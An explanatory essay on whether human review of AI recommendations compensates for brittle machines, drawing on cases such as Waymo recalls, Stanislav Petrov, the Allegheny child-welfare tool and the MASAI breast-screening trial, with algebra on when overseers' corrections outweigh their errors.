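# Keeping a human in the loop: can human review of AI recommendations make up for fragile machines?

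## What is a human in the loop, and why do fragile machines seem to need one?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, change or reject a machine's output before it takes effect. Examples include a radiologist reading a scan that software has marked as suspicious, a soldier who must press a button before an automated gun fires, and a programmer who approves each command that an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in many steps by itself) proposes to run. The general term for such a person is overseer.

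The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people in many fields now regard such oversight as a critical, perhaps the last, safeguard. The worry is that a machine can be very good at its job and still fail badly when circumstances change.

### Machine fragility

Machine fragility, or brittleness, is a system's tendency to work well in the conditions its designers expected and fail abruptly outside them. A fragile machine may still be more accurate than people on an average day, which is partly why its failures come as a surprise.

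Machines can fail when an input is unusual. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, Arizona, a tow truck was pulling a backwards-facing pickup truck at an angle across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. A driverless taxi run by Waymo hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Neither taxi had a passenger, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. Vehicles in traffic mostly travel the way they point, so software trained on ordinary traffic probably had few exceptions to learn from.

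By early 2024 Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver and, according to the company's own research, had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. The collisions in Phoenix don't contradict that record. The repeated mistake is worrying because two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same one minutes apart, whereas copies of the same software share the same blind spot. Waymo had updated its whole fleet by 12 January 2024, but an update like this fixes only a problem that has already occurred. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that the company recalled thousands of cars in 2026 after several had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, reported recalls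 in November, after California had barred the cars from its freeways.

In other cases, each input looks ordinary but the conditions in which the model works have changed. Many American hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when COVID-19 arrived. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted 953 alerts a day three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and 1,363 a day three weeks after, although the number of patients had fallen by 35 per cent. Staff at the University of Michigan had found the alerts tolerable in January 2020, but the university paused them in April after nurses reported too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and the model was not at fault for all of the increase,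 because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

Breast screening offers a case with better measurements. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammogram-reading software at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24. The trial ran silently, so it did not affect any woman's care. The software gives each scan a score and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score passes a cut-off. The team had chosen the cut-offs using data from about 2016. At one service the software would have recalled 11.3 per cent of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8 per cent; at the other the figures were 12.3 and 5.3 per cent. The software still ranked scans from least to most suspicious as well as before, but the cut-offs were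 out of date. The reasons included newer X-ray machines, a different mix of cases and human readers who had become more selective. The team found the problem by adding up recalls over about two weeks, and probably no one could have found it by looking at a single scan.

### One decision, three arrangements

People describe human involvement as in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. A single decision at a road junction shows how they differ.

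In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where cars take turns, but that a car may sometimes send a request for confirmation before it goes.

With a person in the loop, the car stops, the software determines when it is the car's turn, and the car waits until someone confirms. With a person on the loop, the car goes when its turn comes, while someone watches and can stop it. With the person out of the loop, the car goes and nobody can intervene, though an engineer may read about it in a log afterward.

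If the person does nothing, a car with a human in the loop stays put, while a car with a human on the loop drives. Staying put is safe in one way, but it can hold up traffic. On the Saturday of the power cut, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and their requests for confirmation built up into a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compares the arrangements by how long a failure runs before it is corrected. An overseer in the loop can, in principle, stop the first wrong action. An overseer on the loop needs time to notice the problem and decide what to do, while the machine keeps acting. With nobody on hand, the failure runs until the task ends or someone comes back, as with a thermostat in an empty house. The damage a failure can do depends on how long it lasts and how dangerous the task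 is. The pace of decisions therefore limits which arrangement is suitable. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), in-the-loop control suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a flight path.

Some real systems are hard to classify as in-the-loop or on-the-loop. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, presents a ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. The two could look almost alike on a screen, with a proposal and a button. But at level 6, an overseer who is away when the time runs out has in effect approved the proposal. By the test of what happens when nobody acts, level 6 belongs with on-the-loop control, even if a vendor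 describes it otherwise.

### Where the phrase comes from

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces today's use of "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. The overseer had a different job in each.

Control engineers used "loop" literally, for a circuit in which sensors measure what a craft is doing, a controller compares that with what it should be doing, the controls move to reduce the difference, and the sensors measure again. *Man in the Loop*, a volume of Smith's *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* (1967), treats the pilot as one component of this circuit. Early aircraft were unstable without a pilot's constant corrections. Autopilots later took over the stabilising, and the pilot became what Smith called a "systems manager". But Smith noted that a pilot who may interrupt the automatic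 controls must have been monitoring them all along, and that someone who takes over may need as long as 15 to 30 seconds to settle into steady control, which can be too long in an emergency.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan named the managerial role human supervisory control. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes a definition in which people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. The definition applies to chemical plants and nuclear reactors as well as aircraft.

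In the debate over weapons, the phrase came to mean that a human must give permission. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, whereas a human on the loop can override the weapon's actions. Scharre's example is C-RAM, which protects American bases from rockets and mortar shells. Software tracks the incoming round and aims the gun. The operator checks that the target is a rocket or a shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to authorise fire. Of the older uses of the phrase, this is the closest to the approval step that people now add to AI recommendations.

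In machine learning, "human in the loop" is also used more loosely, for people whose answers help train the system. *Society-in-the-Loop* counts anyone who marks an email as spam. That person helps the filter make better guesses later but cannot prevent its mistake, since the message has already arrived.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that mixing the meanings of "human in the loop" does harm. A learning loop is not designed to provide oversight. Most decision systems, they add, contain no loop at all, because the decision does not routinely flow back to the sources of the information behind it. In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" is merely told things. A company can therefore advertise a human in the loop and reassure people as if a pilot were at the controls, without saying what the human does. This is a persuasive complaint about vocabulary, and a good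 reason to ask of any system, whether or not it contains a loop, if its output can take effect without a person's agreement.

### The argument for the remedy

The case for putting a person in the loop rarely appears in full, perhaps because it seems obvious. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Machines fail in cases that their makers did not foresee.
2. People understand context, so they are able to recognise such cases.
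3. A person who holds a veto over a machine will notice its failures and use the veto.
4. So a human in the loop secures control over outcomes.

The claim about unforeseen failures is well supported. Cummings calls optimisation algorithms "notoriously brittle" because they account only for the variables that designers identified in advance, and no designer can list everything that weather or an enemy might do. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents, which are promoted for their ability to handle tasks nobody has spelled out step by step. Nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take.

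The claim about context also has a long history. In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council listed what people and machines each do better, and it rated people better at coping with variation. Scharre argues that a soldier who receives the coordinates of their own base as a target will use common sense and suspect a mistake, while a machine will do whatever it is programmed to do. He also describes a US aircrew over Serbia in 1999 who were steering a missile towards the coordinates they had for a radar. Seconds before impact they saw the outline of a church steeple and ditched the missile in a field. No machine had malfunctioned, but the crew recognized the steeple and understood what hitting it would mean.

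Some of this is out of date. The 1951 list also rated machines poor at recognising patterns, but the mammography software that Kelly and colleagues studied detected cancers better than the first human reader when they compared the two on old scans. People's advantage in handling the unexpected may shrink too. But the argument can hold even if machines are better in general, as long as people do well in the cases that machines handle badly.

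The argument depends most on step 3. The first two steps describe machines and people in general, while the third predicts what a particular overseer will do, perhaps late in a shift and after several hundred sound recommendations. Step 3 is also the one researchers can test most directly, by showing overseers known errors and counting how many they correct and how many sound recommendations they wrongly change. Mitchell and colleagues warn that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight", and one reason for doubt is that people sometimes follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves, a tendency known as automation bias.

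Another reason is that a machine's makers cannot tell the overseer to look for failures they did not foresee. Gaube and colleagues note that to intervene, a person must both recognise that action is needed and be able to carry it out. The power to veto a recommendation does not help the overseer recognise when to use it.

### Knowing what the machine is doing

Much of that understanding concerns the machine's automation state, meaning its active mode, the inputs it relies on, how reliable it currently is, and what it will do next. Situation awareness means that the overseer perceives what is going on, understands it, and foresees what comes next.

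An alarm clock illustrates both. Scharre mentions the clock set to p.m. by mistake as a familiar case of brittleness, since it follows its settings exactly. Suppose its owner goes to bed at eleven, wanting to wake at seven. The clock's mode is "alarm on, p.m.". Its input is its own count of the time, which is reliable unless the power has failed. It will next ring at seven in the evening. The owner glances over and perceives the figures 7:00 with a small dot beside them. To understand the display, the owner has to know that the dot stands for p.m., and to foresee the result, the owner has to realise that the alarm won't ring in the morning. An owner who sees the dot without knowing what it means will oversleep, despite having full authority over the clock.

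The clock displays its mode, but a system's current reliability is much harder to display because the system often has no measure of it. In the London screening trial, a score above the cut-off still produced a recommendation to recall, just as it would have in 2016, and no single score showed that the cut-off no longer suited the machines taking the pictures.

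## When has human review caught what the machine got wrong?

Defenders of human review can defend it without showing that people are more accurate than machines, by arguing that the two make different mistakes and that a person can stop a machine before it repeats a mistake. Scharre, a defence analyst, argued for both claims in his 2016 report on autonomous weapons.

### The fail-safe and the centaur

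Scharre assumes a weapon that works well under most conditions. He worries that any complex system eventually fails, however well its makers test it, and that a low failure rate can make a weapon seem safer than it is. If a weapon had a one-in-10,000 chance of firing on friendly forces each time it encountered them, a campaign with millions of such encounters would still lead to hundreds of these shootings.

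Scharre argues that a human in the loop can limit the damage from a machine's failure even without preventing it. He compares a person who must authorise each shot to the circuit breakers in stock markets, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. The person can stop a failure from being repeated, but may well approve the first bad shot. Scharre concedes that this happened when American Patriot air-defence crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but he argues that the crews then regained control and prevented a longer run of shootings.

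Scharre also separates three jobs that a weapon's operator may do: performing tasks essential to making the weapon work, judging whether using it is right, and acting as a fail-safe who halts it when something goes wrong. The aircrew who steered their missile away from a Serbian church did all three. A satellite-guided bomb with a data link would have needed no steering, but a crew who could see the target could still have called it off. So automating the skilled part of a task does not by itself remove the need for a human fail-safe.

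Scharre illustrates the claim about different mistakes with chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997 and a year later launched a form of the game in which a person and a computer play as a team, known as a centaur. The computer checks for blunders, while the person sets the strategy and points the computer's search at promising moves. Scharre wrote in 2016 that centaurs played better than people or computers alone. But he says in a footnote that in fast games, where a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person adds nothing and may introduce errors. He expected computers to improve until the person added nothing at any speed.

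Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical example in which software finds 95 per cent of the nodules on lung scans and radiologists find 90 per cent. He said replacing the radiologists would still be a mistake, because they would find some of the nodules that the software missed.

How much the radiologists would add depends on how often they and the software miss the same nodules. Out of 1,000 nodules, the software misses 50. If the radiologists' misses are unrelated to the software's, they will find 45 of those 50, leaving five. If both miss the same faint nodules, the pair will miss nearly 50. The radiologists must also accept the software's correct findings and reject its false alarms, which is difficult when the software gives no reasons.

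### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known case of a person catching a machine's error occurred in the early hours of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computers reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). Petrov later said that he telephoned his superiors two minutes after the alarm and told them it was false. No missiles arrived. The system had classified sunlight on high clouds as rocket launches.

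Petrov had no way to check the satellite signal, but he knew things that the software did not take into account. He had learned in training that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He also knew that the system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar showed no missiles, but it could not see past the horizon, so this was weak evidence in the first minutes.

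The case can't prove the common claim that Petrov saved the world. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, cites a retired general, Vasily Lata, who says that the satellite system was still on trial and not yet connected to the chain of control. According to the article, analysing the alarm was not Petrov's job. A higher command centre would have compared it with other sources, and only the country's leaders could have ordered a launch. Specialists also disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have launched on a warning alone. Some think its leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

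The PIR Center article is polemical and dismisses Western coverage of Petrov as propaganda, but its point about the chain of command is serious. Petrov was one of several people who might have stopped the error, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the alarm. His recollections also changed between interviews, including on whether he could use reports from the operators watching the satellite pictures.

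Another problem with using Petrov as a model overseer is that his main reason for doubting the alarm would also have led him to doubt a real attack that began with five missiles. He made a good call under great pressure, but one correct call cannot show how often such reasoning would succeed.

### Call workers and the wrong scores

Testing human review requires many decisions in which the machine was wrong and someone later worked out the correct output. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses such a set from the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

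When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a hotline worker decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave its hotline workers a tool that condenses hundreds of items from public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely the authorities are to later remove a child from the home, or how likely someone is to call about the child again. If the removal score reached 18, the tool labelled the report a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

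Some of the tool's database queries returned zero when they should not have, so it displayed wrong scores for some families. Most of the errors were small. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed score and the correct one. They studied 11,802 reports, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

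The workers did pay attention to the tool. They sent about 45 per cent of reports for investigation both before and after they began using it, but they chose different ones. They sent 71 per cent of the reports whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, up from 58 per cent before.

They were also good at catching cases that the tool had scored too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 per cent for investigation when the score was too low, and around 30 per cent otherwise. They were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score the tool displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. Later decisions suggest that the workers were right. Among the investigated families in the 11 to 15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with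 understated scores and for 15 per cent of the others.

The workers did less well with scores that were too high. They sent for investigation 66 per cent of all reports labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those the tool had labelled by mistake. The 43 per cent of mistaken labels they turned down only approximates a catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer corrects, because a report can deserve investigation for reasons the score does not measure. Below the top of the scale, the workers showed little sign of discounting inflated scores. Perhaps they considered an unnecessary visit a smaller mistake than leaving a child in danger.

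The workers may have spotted particular errors in the scores. Or they may have judged each report mainly from the call and the family's records and given the score little weight, correcting errors without noticing them. The second explanation seems at least as likely. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the values it was using, which implies that they had not. This explanation is encouraging for human review, because an overseer with good evidence of their own may not need to know what has gone wrong inside the machine. However, the fault won't be repaired until someone notices it.

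### Radiologists and AI in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a human-machine pair on a much larger scale. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southern Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software called Transpara helped divide the work.

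*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots on the image, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. The radiologists then decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, and could take difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

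Screening also misses some cancers that doctors then diagnose before the next scheduled round. These are called interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results after two years of follow-up. The table combines the main outcomes of both papers, and its interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

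| Outcome | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

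In the AI-supported group, radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened, with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial also showed, as it was designed to, that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. But the difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers could easily be due to chance, so the university's headline about fewer missed cancers overstates the result. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

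Some of this success may have come from radiologists correcting the software, since they rejected many of its warnings. The software gave its top score to 7.2 per cent of examinations, but radiologists recalled only 2.1 per cent of the women. It also flagged about 1 per cent of examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9 per cent of them. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim report on the trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues counted 490 examinations flagged this way. Radiologists recalled 189 of the women, of whom 136 had cancer. Automatic recall would have brought in the other 301, but the report could not yet show how many of them had a cancer that the radiologists had wrongly dismissed.

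As far as the results show, radiologists in MASAI caught the software's misses much less often than they rejected its false alarms. At the same interim stage, screening had found 244 cancers in the AI group, but only six were among the 30,464 examinations with scores from 1 to 7. Radiologists read about 5,000 of these low-scoring examinations for each cancer found, and even some of the six may have been found because the woman had reported a lump.

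MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. In no group did the software decide alone, so the trial shows that the software helped the radiologists but cannot show how much they improved on the software. The 16 radiologists also all worked at a single unit in Malmö, and 14 of them had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of the software's safety could lead radiologists to rely on it too much over time. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

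### What the overseers had in common

In each of these cases the overseer had information besides the machine's output. Petrov knew what kind of attack to expect. The radiologists had the mammograms. The call workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, where a family's history was still correct even when the tool had counted it as zero. An overseer who sees only a score can do little more than agree with it or guess.

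They also had enough time, though the amount varied widely. The crew over Serbia got a clear picture 12 seconds before impact and turned the missile away with three seconds left. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, a little over a minute each. An overseer can recognise a church steeple in an instant but needs longer to read a family's welfare history, so the time required depends on what there is to check.

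The reviewers' authority to refuse varied more. The radiologists had the final say. The call workers needed a supervisor's approval to turn down mandatory investigations, but still turned down about a third of them. Petrov had no power over a launch and, if the PIR Center account is right, was not supposed to interpret the alarm.

Skill may be the hardest condition to preserve. The call workers had learned to judge reports before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder if workers hired later would do as well. In MASAI, the radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms they would read, so they worked without AI in roughly half their sessions. This kept them practised at reading without AI, but an ordinary screening service may have no reason to do the same once it has bought the software. Scharre similarly warns that without training in judgement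 and a culture that holds operators responsible, a soldier becomes "a human in the loop in name only".

These conditions are plausible, but a list drawn from successes cannot show that they are sufficient. An overseer with independent information, time, authority and skill might still approve an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that they could not vary the parts of the process to see which ones mattered.

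Such failures are also harder to find. People retell a catch like Petrov's, but when an overseer approves a wrong recommendation, the record shows an ordinary approval. Nobody can count these errors without another way of learning the right answer. Allegheny County could recalculate its scores, and it let researchers publish what they found. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that such openness is uncommon, even though technical faults like the county's are not.

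The MASAI researchers had to wait two years for the 82 interval cancers in the AI group to appear. Not all were mistakes by the radiologist or the software, because some tumours grow quickly and others do not show up on a mammogram. But Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, which radiologists had cleared.

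## How good must the overseer be for review to help?

An overseer who can correct a machine's mistakes can also overrule recommendations that were right. Gaube and colleagues therefore want oversight to reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI. Review improves decisions only if the overseer's corrections outweigh the new errors, and simple algebra shows how good the overseer must be.

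### The break-even condition

Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right. Let *c* be the overseer's catch rate, and let *f* be the false override rate, the share of right recommendations that the overseer wrongly changes.

After review, a decision can be right for two reasons. Either the machine was right and the overseer left its recommendation alone, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *f*) of cases, or the machine was wrong and the overseer corrected it, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)*c*. So:

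reviewed accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The machine alone would score *a*. Subtracting *a* leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*, the errors that review repairs minus the errors that it creates. Review beats the machine alone only if this difference is positive, which means:

*c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that a recommendation is correct. If a machine is right 95 per cent of the time, those odds are 19 to 1, and it makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. An overseer with a catch rate of 40 per cent corrects 20 of them. If the overseer also wrongly changes 3 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, that adds 28.5 errors, and accuracy falls from 95 to 94.15 per cent. With the same catch rate but a false override rate of 1 per cent, the overseer adds only 9.5 errors, and accuracy rises to 96.05 per cent.

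Review raises accuracy if the overseer's changes correct more errors than they create. An organisation that eventually learns the right answers can check this from its record of overrides, without knowing the machine's overall accuracy.

The bar rises steeply as machines improve:

| Machine's accuracy | Minimum ratio of catch rate to false override rate | Highest false override rate that a 40% catch rate can offset |
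|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 26.7% |
| 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.04% |

The possible gain from review also shrinks as the machine becomes more accurate. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, even a perfect overseer can raise accuracy by only one percentage point.

An overseer who rarely changes anything cannot raise or lower accuracy much. RisCanvi estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites a finding that the tool's users agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time, so their changes can raise or lower accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, however skilled they are.

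### Can an overseer who is worse than the machine improve it?

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic program, DocBot, that is right in 90 per cent of cases, and doctors who are right in 80 per cent. Its question is how often these doctors could tell DocBot's right answers from its wrong ones.

Suppose that each diagnosis is a simple yes or no, and that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's. In 1,000 cases, a doctor who always substitutes their own answer will correct 80 of DocBot's 100 errors, but will also replace 180 of its 900 right answers with wrong ones. The final accuracy is 80 per cent, the same as the doctor would achieve without DocBot.

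A more selective doctor might override DocBot only when the evidence against it is very strong. If this doctor corrects 30 of the 100 errors and wrongly overrides 18 of the 900 right answers, accuracy rises to 91.2 per cent. So an overseer can be less accurate than the machine and still improve its decisions. The overseer needs to be good at judging when their own evidence outweighs nine-to-one odds that the machine is right, which is a different skill from diagnosis.

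Overseers often fall short of this. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 66.7 per cent of the time, so the catch rate had to be at least twice the false override rate. Participants overrode 35.1 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 18.4 per cent of the right ones, a ratio of 1.9. The formula predicts a reviewed accuracy of 66.1 per cent, which matches the observed result and is slightly below the AI's own 66.7 per cent.

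A reader who knew only the final accuracy could not tell this group from one that had approved nearly everything. For much the same reason, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends reporting people's responses to correct AI outputs separately from their responses to incorrect ones.

### When errors differ in cost, and when the machine has a bad day

The calculation so far treats every error as equally bad. If an error that review introduces is *k* times as bad as one it corrects, the bar becomes *k* × *a*/(1 − *a*).

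Suppose the overseer who repaired 20 errors and created 28.5 is screening for cancer. If the overseer catches 20 cancers that the software missed and adds 28.5 unnecessary recalls, review is worthwhile as long as a missed cancer is at least 1.43 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Most people would think it far worse than that. But if the overseer spares 20 healthy women a recall and dismisses 28.5 cancers that the software had found, review does serious harm.

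The machine's accuracy also changes, which matters most for fragile machines. An overseer with a catch rate of 40 per cent and a false override rate of 3 per cent lowers the accuracy of any machine that is right more than about 93 per cent of the time. But if conditions change and a machine's accuracy drops from 95 to 60 per cent, the same overseer repairs 160 errors and creates 18 in 1,000 cases.

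Review of this kind adds 8.5 errors per 1,000 cases on an ordinary day and prevents 142 on a bad one, so it reduces errors overall if more than about one day in 18 is bad. This is probably the best argument for having people review a machine that is usually better than they are. However, the calculation assumes that the overseer catches the same share of errors on bad days as on ordinary ones, and an unfamiliar failure may be harder to recognise. A test in normal conditions can measure how many errors review adds on ordinary days, but not how many it would prevent on bad ones.

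### Two yardsticks

The break-even condition compares reviewed decisions with those of the machine alone. Many studies instead compare a person who has the machine's help with a person who does not. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for cases where the team beats the unaided person, and "human-AI synergy" for cases where it beats both the person and the machine working alone.

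A human-AI team can do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, including two in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people with the AI 69 per cent, which was still below the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the team 90 per cent, better than either people or the AI alone.

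The right baseline for judging a human-machine team depends on what would be used instead. If law, ethics or safety prevents full automation, a person will decide in any case, and it makes sense to ask whether the machine helps that person. If the machine could run alone and someone proposes adding a reviewer as a safeguard, the team has to do better than the machine alone.

Evidence that AI helps clinicians can easily be mistaken for evidence that clinicians make AI safer. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools 23 studies. With AI, clinicians' sensitivity rose from 66 to 79 per cent and their specificity from 82 to 87 per cent, although the review reports that the overall improvement in accuracy was slight and not statistically significant. A hospital might reasonably buy the software on this evidence, but it could not conclude that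 the clinicians made the software safer, because these figures compare clinicians using AI with clinicians working unaided.

### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the 370 resulting effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation. Human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

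The average combines two opposite results. Teams beat both the people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where it was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, review works best with weak machines and worst with strong ones, which are the machines organisations are most tempted to use for automation.

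The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, teams scored 0.27 below the better partner. When they created something, such as text or an image, teams scored 0.19 above, though this estimate rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Approving or rejecting a recommendation is a choice from a fixed set, so the 0.27 loss is the relevant figure here. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

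These results varied greatly between experiments, and laboratory tasks may not resemble real workplaces. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, also notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022–23.

A larger and more recent analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), nevertheless found the same pattern. AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the results. The analysis covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier one. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, human-AI teams beat unaided people by 0.53. Only 171 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in these, teams did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35.

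Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody noticed. But the shortfall appears in two largely separate bodies of research, which makes it hard to attribute to older AI alone.

One reason for the shortfall may be that people know the right answer in too few of the cases the machine gets wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put 1,886 questions to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading long documents and detecting deception. With one set of questions excluded because it was too easy for the AI, the AI was right on 68.9 per cent and the majority of people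 were right on 49.9 per cent. The AI was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9 per cent. Since the AI erred on about 31 per cent, reviewers who relied on what they already knew could have caught at most about 29 per cent of its errors.

Xu and colleagues also tested help from the AI on 191 questions where its confidence was low. People saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's own 37.7. Most of the gain came from accepting good suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 where it was wrong. People with the AI's help therefore did better than either people or the AI alone, but showed little ability to catch its errors.

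Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a more successful combination. Researchers pooled diagnoses by people and AI models on more than 2,100 realistic written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than either people or AI alone because people and AI made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. But pooling differs from giving one person a veto over one machine, because the other opinions in a pool can outvote a doctor's mistaken objection.

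### More willing to use the algorithm, and less accurate

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested how human review affects both accuracy and people's willingness to use an algorithm. In the study, 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw a short profile of each student, with details such as family background and favourite subject. They chose whether to get a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

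People without the power to adjust chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. The power to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points and made people more confident in their predictions. But the average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile ranks, a small but statistically significant increase.

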